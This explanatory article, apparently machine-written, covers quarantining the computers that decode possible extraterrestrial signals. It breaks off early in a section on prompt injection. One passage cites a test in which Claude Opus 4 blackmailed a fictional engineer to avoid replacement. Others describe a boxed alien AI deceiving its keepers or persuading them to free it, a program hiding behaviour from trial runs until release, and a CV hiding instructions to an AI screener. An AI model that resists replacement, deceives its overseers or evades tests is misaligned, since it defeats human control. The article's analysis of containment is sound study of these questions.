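# Isolating an AI system that decodes unknown external signals

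## The proposal and its origins

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology beyond the solar system, mostly by listening with radio telescopes for signals that no natural source would produce. Astronomers have found no such signal, but a few physicists, astronomers and computer specialists have asked what the recipients should do if one arrived with a message in it, since nobody would know who had sent it, why, or in what code.

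One proposed safeguard is to isolate the equipment that decodes an unknown signal. Operators would record the signal, copy the recording to a computer that cannot connect to any other machine, decode it there, and review the results before releasing them. Fuller versions give the computer its own power supply and only one or two limited channels to its operators, such as a plain-text screen. How much protection this would give depends on what the signal contains and what kind of machine decodes it.

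### What decoding involves

Nobody has decoded a message from another civilization, but astronomers have practised on invented ones. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), René Heller of the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research in Göttingen described what he considers the largest blind trial of this kind. On 26 April 2016, he posted a string of 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook. He asked readers to suppose that it had come from a star about 50 light years away, and he set six questions about the senders.

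A solver can start from the length alone. The number 1,902,341 is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, so only six line lengths divide the message evenly, apart from one digit and the whole string. If the lines are 359 digits long, and each 1 is drawn as a black dot and each 0 as a white one, the string becomes seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page is a frame that marks the edges. The second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 primes. Together they show how the sender writes numbers. The other four pages are pictures of a wave, one of the senders, their transmitter, and a group of astronomical bodies. Each picture has two numbers at the top.

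The numbers took more thought. The first one above the wave is about 1.6368 × 10³⁴. The receivers have measured the signal's wavelength, which is about 66 centimetres. Dividing the wavelength by the number gives 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, about two and a half times the Planck length, a unit that physicists derive from constants of nature alone. Multiplying the result of the division by the number above the alien figure, 6.048 × 10³⁴, gives a height of 2.45 metres.

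By the deadline of 3 June, Heller had received 66 correct solutions from 71 people. About half were independent, and the rest drew on hints and spoilers other participants had posted online. The test was generous because Heller shared a planet and a scientific education with his solvers and gave away the factorization as one of three hints. He conceded that his questions may also have steered people towards the right reading, and he noted that a real message might have no single correct interpretation.

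The solvers' programs, written in Python, C, Matlab and other languages, treated the message purely as data, reading digits and drawing dots. Nothing in the message had to run. Michael Hippke, of Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, observed in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018) that once people recognize such a message as a picture, they can print it and study it on paper. Any harm would then have to come from its meaning. Hippke and Learned contrasted this with a larger message whose sender had compressed it to save transmission time. The rules for unpacking it would themselves be a program, and carrying them out could take billions of steps, too many to do by hand. The receivers would have to let a computer execute instructions that a stranger wrote. A program contained in the signal and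 run by the receivers on purpose is a message program, and it is the main reason anyone proposes an isolated machine.

Heller's trial also shows a drawback of isolation. His rules allowed any collaboration and encouraged open discussion, and half of the correct answers benefited from it. A team working in isolation would lose most of that help.

### An AI that decodes and an AI that arrives

Artificial intelligence has two roles in this subject, and writers often shift between them. An AI can be the tool that decodes the recorded signal into something people can interpret, or it can be the content of the message.

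People would build and train an AI decoder on Earth, and they could test it on invented messages like Heller's before giving it the unknown signal. Astronomers already use AI at an earlier stage. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, described how Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, applies it to hundreds of hours of telescope data to pick out candidate signals. Reading a message is very different from sorting recordings, but a team with a real message would surely try similar tools. The concerns are fairly ordinary ones about software. The signal might trigger a flaw in the decoder. The decoder might produce a fluent but wrong translation that people believe. If it had access to a network, it might act on something in the signal before anyone had looked at the output. All of this could happen without an intelligent program in the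 signal or a hostile sender.

An AI in the message would be a program that someone else wrote, and the receivers would know nothing about how it was developed or what it was for. Hippke and Learned imagined a transmission that opens with a declaration of friendship and then offers a galactic library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. The fears are that such an AI would serve the sender's ends, bargain with its keepers or deceive them, and supply designs that people would build without understanding them. Isolation would then mean keeping a boxed AI, which is confined to a machine from which it can only answer questions. Charbonneau reported that many SETI scientists think AI is what their search is most likely to find. She interpreted that expectation as partly a projection of worries about technology on Earth. No observation so far supports or contradicts it.

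Evidence about an AI decoder does not always apply to a program from another civilization, or the reverse. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) supports the worry about an alien AI with a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. People trained that model on human writing, as they would an AI decoder, so the result is directly relevant to a decoder but applies to an alien program only by analogy. Likewise, a proof that no stranger's program is safe to run would have little bearing on a decoder that runs no such program. Both systems could be involved if people gave an AI decoder a signal that contained a program and the means to run it.

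### Terms for keeping a system apart

A team might copy its recording onto a computer with no wired or wireless connection to any other machine, a separation called an *air gap*. The decoder would run on that computer inside a *sandbox*, a software environment that limits what a program can read, write and contact. The sandbox's protection depends on the quality of the software that enforces it. The air gap doesn't rely on that software, but it does rely on the people who carry the recording in and the results out.

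A *channel* is any path by which information can pass between the isolated system and the outside. Memory sticks, printers, and screens are channels, as is an operator who reads the screen and then leaves. A system with no channels would be perfectly isolated but useless. Hippke and Learned argued that researchers gain nothing by running an AI contained in the message unless they converse with it. Designers therefore have to decide which few channels to keep and how much information may pass through each.

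*Containment* means keeping a system's effects within chosen limits, and isolation is one way to do this. Containment can fail even when isolation holds. For example, a machine with no outside connection could display the design of a dangerous device, and its operators could then build the device.

*Quarantine* means isolating material until people have examined it and someone has decided whether to release it. Advocates cite as the precedent the treatment of the first Moon rocks, which the Apollo astronauts brought back in 1969. But a signal, unlike a rock, may repeat, and then anyone with a suitable antenna can make another copy, so quarantining one recording protects very little. Quarantine is also a more modest aim than decontamination, a term used throughout this literature for removing whatever is harmful. Hippke and Learned argued that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with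 certainty. If they are right, a quarantine could still allow time for study, but a decision to release the message would always carry risk.

### From television drama to a request for quarantine

The danger appeared in fiction soon after Frank Drake carried out the first radio search, Project Ozma, in 1960. In October 1961 the BBC began to broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a seven-part serial by the cosmologist Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. Its scientists pick up a radio signal with instructions for an advanced computer. They build the computer themselves, so no one has to break into anything, and then follow its instructions for making a living being. One of the scientists comes to suspect that the being's purpose is to subjugate humanity.

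Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the same idea. According to Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, remarked in 1970 that there is one area in which a sender can transmit "the cat itself" instead of a picture of a cat. Radio can carry a program itself, but only a description of an animal or machine. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a hostile program of this kind. As Turchin summarizes it in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, the intelligent program promises its finders new opportunities, tricks them, copies itself by the million, destroys them, and then uses their planet's resources to transmit itself to further victims.

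In all of these cases, the message contains an AI, or at least a program. The request for quarantine grew out of a more ordinary project, SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 1999. The project divided recordings from the 305-metre radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico into small portions and sent them over the internet to volunteers. A screensaver on each volunteer's computer searched its portion for signals when the owner was away. Millions of personal computers took part. FermiNews' *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence, Down on the Farm* (1999) reported that by the end of that year some machines at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory in Illinois, were searching SETI data when idle.

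Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, and Nancy Carrigan wrote about the danger of signals from space in *The Siren Stars*, a story that *Analog* serialized in 1970. Richard Carrigan raised the danger as a practical matter at a bioastronomy conference in 2002 and published the paper, *The Ultimate Hacker*, two years later (Carrigan 2004). He started from the accepted, if remote, possibility of biological contamination from space and suggested that a signal might carry harmful information in a similar way. The standard reply is that the logic and code of terrestrial computers are so peculiar to Earth that they protect against any outsider. Carrigan offered ways to test that reply and to decontaminate signals. His longer paper, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, followed in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006.

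Carrigan's 2006 paper also makes an argument about message size, which is more convincing today than its worry about screensavers. Carrigan put a desktop operating system of the time at about one gigabyte, and an education through graduate school at between one and ten. He assumed an interstellar link of roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, Heller's whole test message would arrive in 19 seconds and a gigabyte in about 22 hours. A patient sender could therefore transmit far more than any team could read. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes Carrigan as writing that, with a message of that size, "the underlying intent of the message would not be apparent". People would have to process it by machine before they knew what it was.

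Accounts of what Carrigan wanted done differ in emphasis. Sample wrote in the *Guardian* (*Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, 2005) that he wanted safety features in the SETI network to trap a damaging signal before it could reach the internet. *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), a press release from the SETI League, an association of amateur and professional searchers, likened his plan to the handling of the Moon rocks. The computer security specialist Marcus Leech, in his rebuttal *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, understood him to be asking for a quarantine of SETI data and special care that no computer execute the received bits as code. Hippke and Learned credit him with the use of isolated, quarantined machines for analysis.

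These measures serve different purposes. A filter between the telescope and the volunteers protects the volunteers, but not the laboratory that holds the original recording. A rule against executing received bits forbids anyone to run a message program at all, and a laboratory that intends to run one anyway needs an isolated machine. Neither Leech nor Hippke and Learned attribute to Carrigan a separate power supply or any provision for an AI as the decoder. The practice that alarmed him ended in March 2020, when SETI@home stopped sending out data. The part of his proposal that remains relevant is the general rule that someone should examine a signal in isolation before it circulates.

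That rule has since gained some support. Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Britain, told Cooper in January 2026 that one might study a download under quarantine with no external network connections, although he doubted that the quarantine would hold against a very advanced sender. He is leading the revision of the principles that SETI researchers follow after a detection, and the draft does not expressly address the risk. Hippke and Learned were more doubtful. They argued that an AI in the message would eventually persuade people to release it from any confinement, but they still strongly encouraged people to read whatever arrives, because they judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

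Carrigan's critics thought the precaution unnecessary. In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security writer Bruce Schneier treated the threat as a far-fetched film plot. Leech calculated how many guesses a sender with no knowledge of terrestrial computers would need to break into one unaided, and concluded that the sender would have practically no chance of infecting it. Alexei Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, holds that the danger is real, but his argument barely addresses Leech's. In Turchin's scenario the sender does not have to guess, because the message includes the plan of a simple computer, which people build or emulate themselves.

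## How a received signal could harm a computer

A computer stores both programs and data as strings of binary digits, and nothing in a string marks it as instructions or as part of a picture. A recorded signal does nothing while it sits on a disk. It can act on the computer only if the processor runs some part of it as instructions.

A signal could harm a computer if the computer ran code contained in it. This could happen by accident, if a fault in the receiving software led the processor to treat part of the recording as instructions. Carrigan meant this kind of infection when he warned of a hacker in space. The code could also run because people recognized a message program in the signal and decided to run it. The sender would need to know a great deal about computers on Earth to cause an infection, but far less to send a message program, because the receivers would work out how to run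 it.

### How data can turn into instructions

The best-known fault of this kind is the *buffer overflow*. A program sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. Suppose the buffer holds 1,024 bytes and the programmer forgot to check the length of the input. If 1,100 bytes arrive, the last 76 overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. Often that includes a *return address*, the memory location of the next instruction the processor will run when the current task ends. An attacker can choose the extra bytes to replace the return address with the address of the buffer. The processor then jumps to the buffer and runs the attacker's instructions.

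SETI software has contained such a fault. *SETI@home client vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2003), a notice from CERT/CC, an American centre that tracks software flaws, warned that an attacker could run code on volunteers' computers. FreeBSD's *seti@home remotely exploitable buffer overflow* (2004) traced the fault to the code that handled replies from the project's server. An attacker had to set up a false server on Earth to exploit it, and programs for doing so were widely available. SETI@home released a corrected version.

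Carrigan claimed that the signal itself might do something similar. Sample reported that Carrigan's main concern was that a signal released on the internet unchecked could cause widespread damage to computers, by intention or by accident. Turchin wrote in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* that Carrigan still believed in 2006 that a signal could infect computers directly, after programmers had criticized the idea. They had made the standard objection that no outsider could guess how Earth's computers work, and had added that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory.

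Separating data from code in memory gives only limited protection. Return addresses are stored among the data, so attackers who cannot run their own bytes can often overwrite those addresses to chain together pieces of the program already in memory. But they need to know that program well, so the objection about guessing is stronger.

Most telescope data would never reach a decoder. Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, pointed out that SETI receivers average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes. If a message arrives at 100,000 bits a second, averaging over one second merges 100,000 bits into a single reading of signal strength, which destroys the message. Anderson (2025) described how SETI@home's analysis looked for brief excesses of power in narrow frequency bands. It found billions of them without reading any message.

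Averaging gives no protection once astronomers want to read a detected signal's content, because they would then have to record the individual digits. It also gives less protection in searches for laser flashes. According to NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a rewritten copy of a 2003 Space.com story, Shostak conceded that such a search could rather easily record a long series of ones and zeroes.

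### Leech's calculation

Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, tried to estimate how long a sender would have to keep guessing. He assumed that astronomers had already found the signal, were tracking it precisely, and were saving every digit. He also assumed that both ends had an antenna the size of Arecibo's and that the data arrived at Carrigan's rate of 100,000 bits a second, which he rounded to 10 kilobytes a second.

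He then assumed, generously, that the sender knows Earth's computers use binary digits, group them into bytes of eight, and use memory addresses of about 32 digits. The sender also knows that programmers often forget to check the length of their input. It assumes that buffer sizes are powers of two, which leaves only ten sizes to try between 128 and 65,536 bytes. But it gets no reply, so it would never learn whether an attempt had come close.

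To replace the return address, the sender has to know what lies between the buffer and that address. This depends on the program, the processor, and the compiler (the tool that translated the program into machine instructions). Leech allowed for 10⁸ possible layouts, only one of them correct. The part of the message that has to match the layout would be 256 to 4,096 bytes long and take 25 milliseconds to 0.4 seconds to send. Trying every layout once would take between a month and about a year and a half.

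The sender also has to supply the right new address, and Leech put the number of candidates at roughly 10⁹. Both guesses must be right in the same attempt, so the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10⁸ × 10⁹, or 1 in 10¹⁷. At 25 milliseconds each, 10¹⁷ attempts take 2.5 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 80 million years. On average the sender would succeed in half that time. With the longest version of the layout, the total is 1.3 billion years.

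Even if the sender makes the processor jump to the right place, the bytes there must form a working program for a processor the sender has never seen. Leech wrote a short program that overwrites a disk with random data, and he estimated that a skilled programmer could fit it into about 400 bytes. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, had a 376-byte payload. Leech guessed that 10⁸ different 400-byte strings would immediately wreck a system, out of what he calculated as 10⁹⁸⁰ possible strings of that length.

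That total is too high. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁶³. With the corrected figure, one random string in 10⁹⁵⁵ would do the damage. Leech doubled the length to 800 bytes to leave room for code that spreads to other computers, and calculated overall odds of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸ per attempt. With the same correction, the odds are about 10⁻¹⁹³⁵, which is still negligible.

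Leech made clear that the inputs are guesses. If a sender could narrow down the layouts and addresses by a factor of a billion, the 80 million years would shrink to a month. The odds of hitting on a working program are much less sensitive to the guesses. Leech's count of harmful strings is probably far too low, because it leaves out strings whose first 30 bytes do the damage before the processor reaches the rest. But there are 10⁷² strings of 30 bytes, so a sender who knew nothing about the processor would still have no realistic chance.

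Crashing a program takes much less skill than controlling it. An overlong input that overwrites the return address with a meaningless number will usually crash the program. CERT/CC listed failure of the SETI@home software among the possible effects of the 2003 flaw. A real signal could therefore crash a badly written decoder without anyone intending it, which would inconvenience the laboratory but not threaten anyone else.

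### Senders who know the software

Leech's result holds only for a sender who knows nothing about the receiving system. In io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the SETI group at Berkeley, considered a better-informed sender. He said his group's software never decoded or executed its input, but the group also didn't check that input as strictly as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet. A sender with very deep knowledge of the group's programs and computers might be able to overflow a buffer with a suitable sequence of signals. Siemion added that a sender who knew that much would do better to attack the thousands of satellite ground stations, or the billions of mobile phones that constantly scan for a mast's signal.

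Distance makes such knowledge hard to get. Shostak noted in 2018 that anyone more than 40 light years away could not yet know that people had personal computers, and that anyone more than 80 light years away could not know about computers at all. For a signal that has already arrived, the limits are half those distances, because the news had to travel out before the signal could travel back. A signal that arrived in 2026 from 20 light years away would have been sent in 2006, when the latest news from Earth to reach the sender dated from 1986. SETI@home sent out data from 1999 to 2020, so a sender would have had to be within about ten light years to learn about the program and attack it during that time. Even a sender that close would need a copy of the software, which it could not get from television broadcasts.

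A probe inside the solar system could avoid the problem of distance. Hippke and Learned listed earlier suggestions that one might be orbiting the Earth or the Moon, where it could presumably listen to radio traffic at close range, but nobody has found such a probe.

A forger on Earth would have none of these difficulties, because they could study the observatory's software in detail. A commenter on Centauri Dreams argued that a signal that worked as a virus would be strong evidence that it had *not* come from another civilization. This seems right, and it gives the precaution a more practical purpose, since the unknown sender may be a hoaxer, a criminal or a government that has slipped a file into the observatory's data.

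Ordinary attacks on the programs that open pictures, documents and videos succeed because these decoders are large and complicated and take many quantities from the file itself, such as the width of a picture or the length of a block of text. If a decoder trusts a false length, it may write past the end of its buffer. An attacker can get a copy of the decoder, study its code, and test thousands of malformed files privately until one works, then send the victim only that file. Leech noted that researchers have studied blind attacks of this type, but those still depend on replies from the target.

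Successful malware therefore tends to be specialized. Shostak pointed out that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, attacked computers that ran Windows. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, told io9 that more general viruses are less efficient, and that one from space would have to be general "to a fantastic degree". He still took the risk more seriously than Siemion did and suggested disconnecting SETI equipment from other networks, although he admitted that this would be difficult.

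An attacker needs to know how the decoding software works, so a laboratory can make an attack harder by writing a small decoder that checks every length and keeping its code private. Leech remarked that nobody can attack a properly constructed program through its data. If the team instead uses standard image viewers and conversion tools, it runs the recording through the programs that attackers know best. An AI model used as the decoder would have a further weakness, because text in its input can steer it even without a memory error.

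### Programs that people run on purpose

A sender does not need to exploit a software fault if it can persuade people to run its program. Turchin imagined a hostile message with five parts: a beacon, an introduction to the sender's language, bait, the design of a simple computer, and code for that computer to run.

The beacon attracts attention. It might be a star whose light has an obviously artificial pattern, visible over thousands or even hundreds of millions of light years. Near it, a weaker transmitter repeatedly sends the rest of the message as a stream of binary digits. The language lesson consists of pictures, sent line by line as in early television. One picture might show a photograph of a transistor beside a symbol for it. Turchin expects people to recognize the photograph, because anyone who can receive a radio signal must know what goes into a radio. With enough such symbols,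 the sender can draw the circuit of a computer.

The bait gives people a reason to run the code. Turchin suggested that it could be an offer of help with medicine and energy, a promise of power over all other recipients, a warning about a common enemy, or an invitation to join a galactic internet. He said any of these might be genuine. Only the code is strictly necessary, and the other parts of the message are there to get people to notice, understand and run it.

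The computer can be very simple. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a short table of rules. A suitable machine of this kind can run any program that any other computer can, given enough tape and time. Turchin wrote that it needs six commands, or four in a later variant. An ordinary computer could simulate such a machine at trillions of steps a second. The program could begin by describing a faster machine and then continue on that one.

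A sender could also teach a programming language directly, without the circuit. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) shows how this might begin. If a message contains the lines "1 ? 1 = 2", "1 ? 2 = 3" and "2 ? 2 = 4", the reader can work out that the unknown symbol means addition. Similar exercises could introduce comparison, choice between two courses of action, storage in memory and reusable procedures, and a language needs little more than these. Paul Fitzpatrick, a computer scientist then at MIT, worked out a complete example called CosmicOS. Its four basic symbols are the two binary digits and a pair of brackets.

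World of Weird Things' *how not to download a sinister alien a.i*, a reply to Turchin, doubted that any of this would work. Computers on Earth can exchange text and pictures because people spent decades agreeing on standards, and an alien sender would share none of them. A simple greeting might take years to decipher, and instructions for an AI far longer. The post also doubted that anyone would spend billions on a machine without knowing its purpose.

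The doubt about teaching is reasonable, because people invented both CosmicOS and Heller's test message, and only people have tried to read them. The question about money is a weaker objection, because imitating a simple machine on an existing computer costs almost nothing. Turchin argued that if tens of thousands of people had the program, one of them would run it out of curiosity.

A friendly sender might include programs too. McConnell gives the example of a photograph of the Earth that takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed. Compression reduces it to 12.9 megabytes if every detail is kept, and to about 0.4 if some detail is lost. A sender would also want to add error-correcting codes, which let the receiver repair damaged stretches without asking for a repeat. But compressed and coded data look like random digits to anyone who doesn't know the method, and the method is almost impossible to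 guess. The simplest solution is to send the unpacking program as well. McConnell thought it would be surprising if a real message contained no programs.

The size of a message would hardly limit such a sender, since a gigabyte would arrive in less than a day at Carrigan's rate. The table gives transmission times for some of McConnell's examples and for estimates by Carrigan that Centauri Dreams reported.

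| Content | Size | Time at 100,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Program and starting data to simulate 1,000 bodies in a planetary system | 100 kilobytes | 8 seconds |
| Photograph of the Earth, heavily compressed | 0.4 megabytes | 33 seconds |
| The same photograph, uncompressed | 27 megabytes | 36 minutes |
| Information in the human genome | 0.05 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| Desktop operating system of about 2006 | 1 gigabyte | 22 hours |
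| Education through graduate school (upper estimate) | 10 gigabytes | 9 days |
| A lifetime of images, one a minute | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.5 years |

These times are for perfect, uninterrupted reception. The Earth's rotation would interrupt a single telescope's reception every day, so a receiver would need several repeats of the message. Turchin assumed a much slower link of 100 bits a second, which would take two and a half years to send a gigabyte.

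It is unclear whether an intelligent program would fit into a gigabyte. Turchin's scenario requires an AI that is small enough to transmit and can improve itself after it arrives. The genome figure may make this look easier than it is, because a genome produces a mind only with the help of a living cell and years of experience, and the table counts neither.

### Where reading ends and running begins

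Hippke and Learned argued that reading a message without running any code is harder than it sounds. Besides compression, they gave the example of a formula in the notation that scientists type into typesetting software. The notation is hard to read until the software turns it into a printed equation. But the software is also a complete programming language, so a document written for it is a program and may contain a virus. Readers of a long technical message with its own layout rules would face the same problem.

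The typesetting example has a limit, because a stranger could not write a virus for software on Earth without knowing that software. The danger would have to lie in the sender's own rules, and receivers have some choice about how to follow those. According to NBC News Clone, Carrigan thought that a sender would have every reason to make the method of compression completely clear. If so, people could study the description and write their own unpacking program, which would only read the message and produce pictures or text. Carrigan apparently also thought that a message shorter than 100 kilobytes that repeated every ten seconds or so would need few precautions. The difficulty arises with programs that are too large or too strange for people to rewrite.

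### Can anyone judge a program before it runs?

A recipient of such a program would naturally inspect it first and run it only if it is safe. Several mathematical results limit what inspection can achieve, and some writers have concluded from them that containment is impossible.

The oldest of these results concerns the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop when it receives a given input. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can answer it. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could use it inside a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite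 of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

The mathematician Henry Rice extended this result in the 1950s. *Rice's theorem* concerns what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property. For example, no procedure can decide in general whether two programs always give the same results, or whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or what the program does in its first thousand steps.

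Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to malicious software in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. Suppose a detector could classify every program correctly. One could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the detector classifies it as not a virus. Either classification would be wrong, so no such detector can exist. People have used virus scanners ever since, though the scanners miss some viruses and raise some false alarms.

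Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extended the argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assumed the best case, that someone has defined harm to humans precisely enough for a computer to test for it. They then asked whether anyone could write a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm humans when it receives input D.

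The proof turns this question into the halting problem. For any program T and any input I, one can write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without any connection to the outside and, if T finishes, does something known to harm people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether HaltHarm was harmful could also always tell whether T stops. Since nobody can do that for every T and I, nobody can write the Harm procedure.

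Alfonseca and colleagues called a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the Harm procedure, so they concluded that containment is incomputable. To apply this result, they assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) used Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard.

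### What the proofs leave open

All these results concern a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can contain a powerful AI, but he noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works "only for arbitrary programs". A laboratory with one message program needs an answer only for that program, and the theorems do not rule out finding that answer.

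A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues used the *busy beaver* to show how hard such problems are. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all machines with the same number of rules, and no general procedure can identify one. When their paper appeared, the best known machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had been unable to settle whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, a group of mostly amateur mathematicians, settled every remaining case and gave a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer.

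Engineers can verify individual programs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged such proofs but thought them useless for a superintelligence, because they apply to restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, so the restriction is less severe than the paper suggests. A stronger objection is that the seL4 proof relied on a specification and took more than ten person-years of work. A gigabyte of program text received in a signal would have tens of millions of lines, and nobody on Earth would have a specification for it.

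Melo and colleagues proposed to avoid the difficulty by building AI systems only from parts with proven properties, since proven parts can combine into a proven whole. The receivers of a message cannot do this, because the sender has already chosen the parts. A considerate sender could help them if the sender knew about *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys certain rules, for instance that it never writes outside its own memory. The recipient's computer can check the proof, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. However, the proof would cover only the rules that the sender had thought to prove.

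A safety check can also be useful even if it wrongly rejects some harmless programs. The containment that Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out has to block every harmful program and permit every harmless one. A laboratory could instead refuse to run anything it cannot prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, perhaps nearly all of them, but it would never have to decide the difficult cases. A machine with no channel to the outside does not need a Harm procedure either. The proof itself assumes that T can do no harm while it runs without a connection to the outside. Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that people could isolate an AI completely, but objected that they would then lose its benefits, which is an objection about the AI's value and not about computability.

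Operators can also stop any program after a fixed number of steps. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps, they can run it for a million steps. Melo and colleagues would require every AI model to reach an end state after a finite number of steps. Such a limit restricts how long a program can act, but it does not make its actions safe during that time. A fast computer running a trillion steps a second carries out about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ steps in a day.

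For simple tasks, the receivers could choose a programming language in which every program must stop. Unpacking a compressed picture needs only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. If the language allows no other loops and has no instructions for opening files or contacting other machines, the sender's unpacking rules can do little except produce a picture or fail to produce one. An AI program would presumably need a less restricted language.

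The theorems also assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could settle the question by watching the program for long enough. But for a computer with one gigabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits, so such questions can be infeasible to settle in practice even where the theorems don't apply.

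For a team with a real message program, the lack of a definition of harm would probably be a more serious problem than undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed there was a definition, but nobody has supplied one. If a program prints the design of a machine, the harm depends on what the machine does and who builds it, and inspecting the program could not reveal either. McConnell warned that people might be able to run a message program without understanding how it works or what it is for, as already happens with AI models on Earth. Analysts regularly work out what terrestrial malware does without its source code, but they know the processor it runs on and the systems it attacks, and they can usually guess what its author wanted.

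Trial runs have a similar weakness. They can reveal that a program is dangerous, but if it behaves well in an isolated machine, the team has learned only how it behaves under those conditions. An author who expected tests could encrypt part of the program with a key derived from information that the program would receive only after its release, such as a live news feed. The team could watch the program for years and never see that part run.

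## When the decoder is a trained AI model

A conventional decoder follows rules that a programmer wrote and can check. A trained AI model instead uses numerical weights, often billions of them, that a training procedure adjusted to fit a large set of examples. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights how the model will handle an input unlike any of those examples, and an unknown signal would probably be such an input.

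### What AI does in SETI today

AI now helps astronomers sort candidate signals from interference. It has decoded no alien message, because none has arrived. *Are we alone in the universe?* (Howells, 2025) describes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that picks up about 11 million signals from human technology in two hours of observation with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. Fixed rules automatically filter out 99.6 per cent of them. A person would need at least 12 hours to inspect the remaining 45,000, so the team is training a neural network to recognize types of interference that volunteers have labelled.

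Breakthrough Listen uses AI in a similar way. Its telescopes point at a star for five minutes, then at another position for five minutes, and repeat this twice. A signal that appears only when the telescope points at the star deserves a closer look. Croft (2026) reports in *The Robots are Coming* that one neural network searched 120 terabytes of such observations, covering 820 stars, and found candidates that earlier software had missed. None reappeared when astronomers observed the same stars again.

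Researchers have only begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in this work. Croft described early trials in which the Breakthrough Listen team shows plots of candidate signals to models that accept both images and text, and asks them to classify each signal and explain their answer. In some examples the models correctly rejected interference that was visible in both telescope positions, but the team is still comparing their accuracy with that of older methods.

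All of this work is about whether a signal is artificial. Garrett (2026) warned in *Beyond the Beacon* that success at this task doesn't imply success at working out what a signal means. Machine learning already recognizes modulation, the way a sender varies a radio wave to carry information, because researchers can state that problem precisely and supply examples with known answers. They have no correctly translated alien messages to use as examples for interpretation.

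As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on a realistic message in an unknown code. Heller's test message would no longer be a fair test, because his solution has been public for years and a model could have learned it in training. The closest recent exercise is A Sign in Space, an art and science project that transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Garrett reported that participants extracted the signal within days but took another year to uncover the image inside, a diagram of amino acids. He acknowledged that language models might make such work easier, but expected quick partial results to increase the pressure to act on uncertain readings.

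### Why text can steer a language model

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, and calculates which token is likely to come next. If an operator asks it to summarize a document, the request and the document arrive in the same sequence. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes how this gives the document the same authority as the user's instruction. Anyone who can put text into the document can therefore try to change what the model does, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the employer's AI system to approve it.

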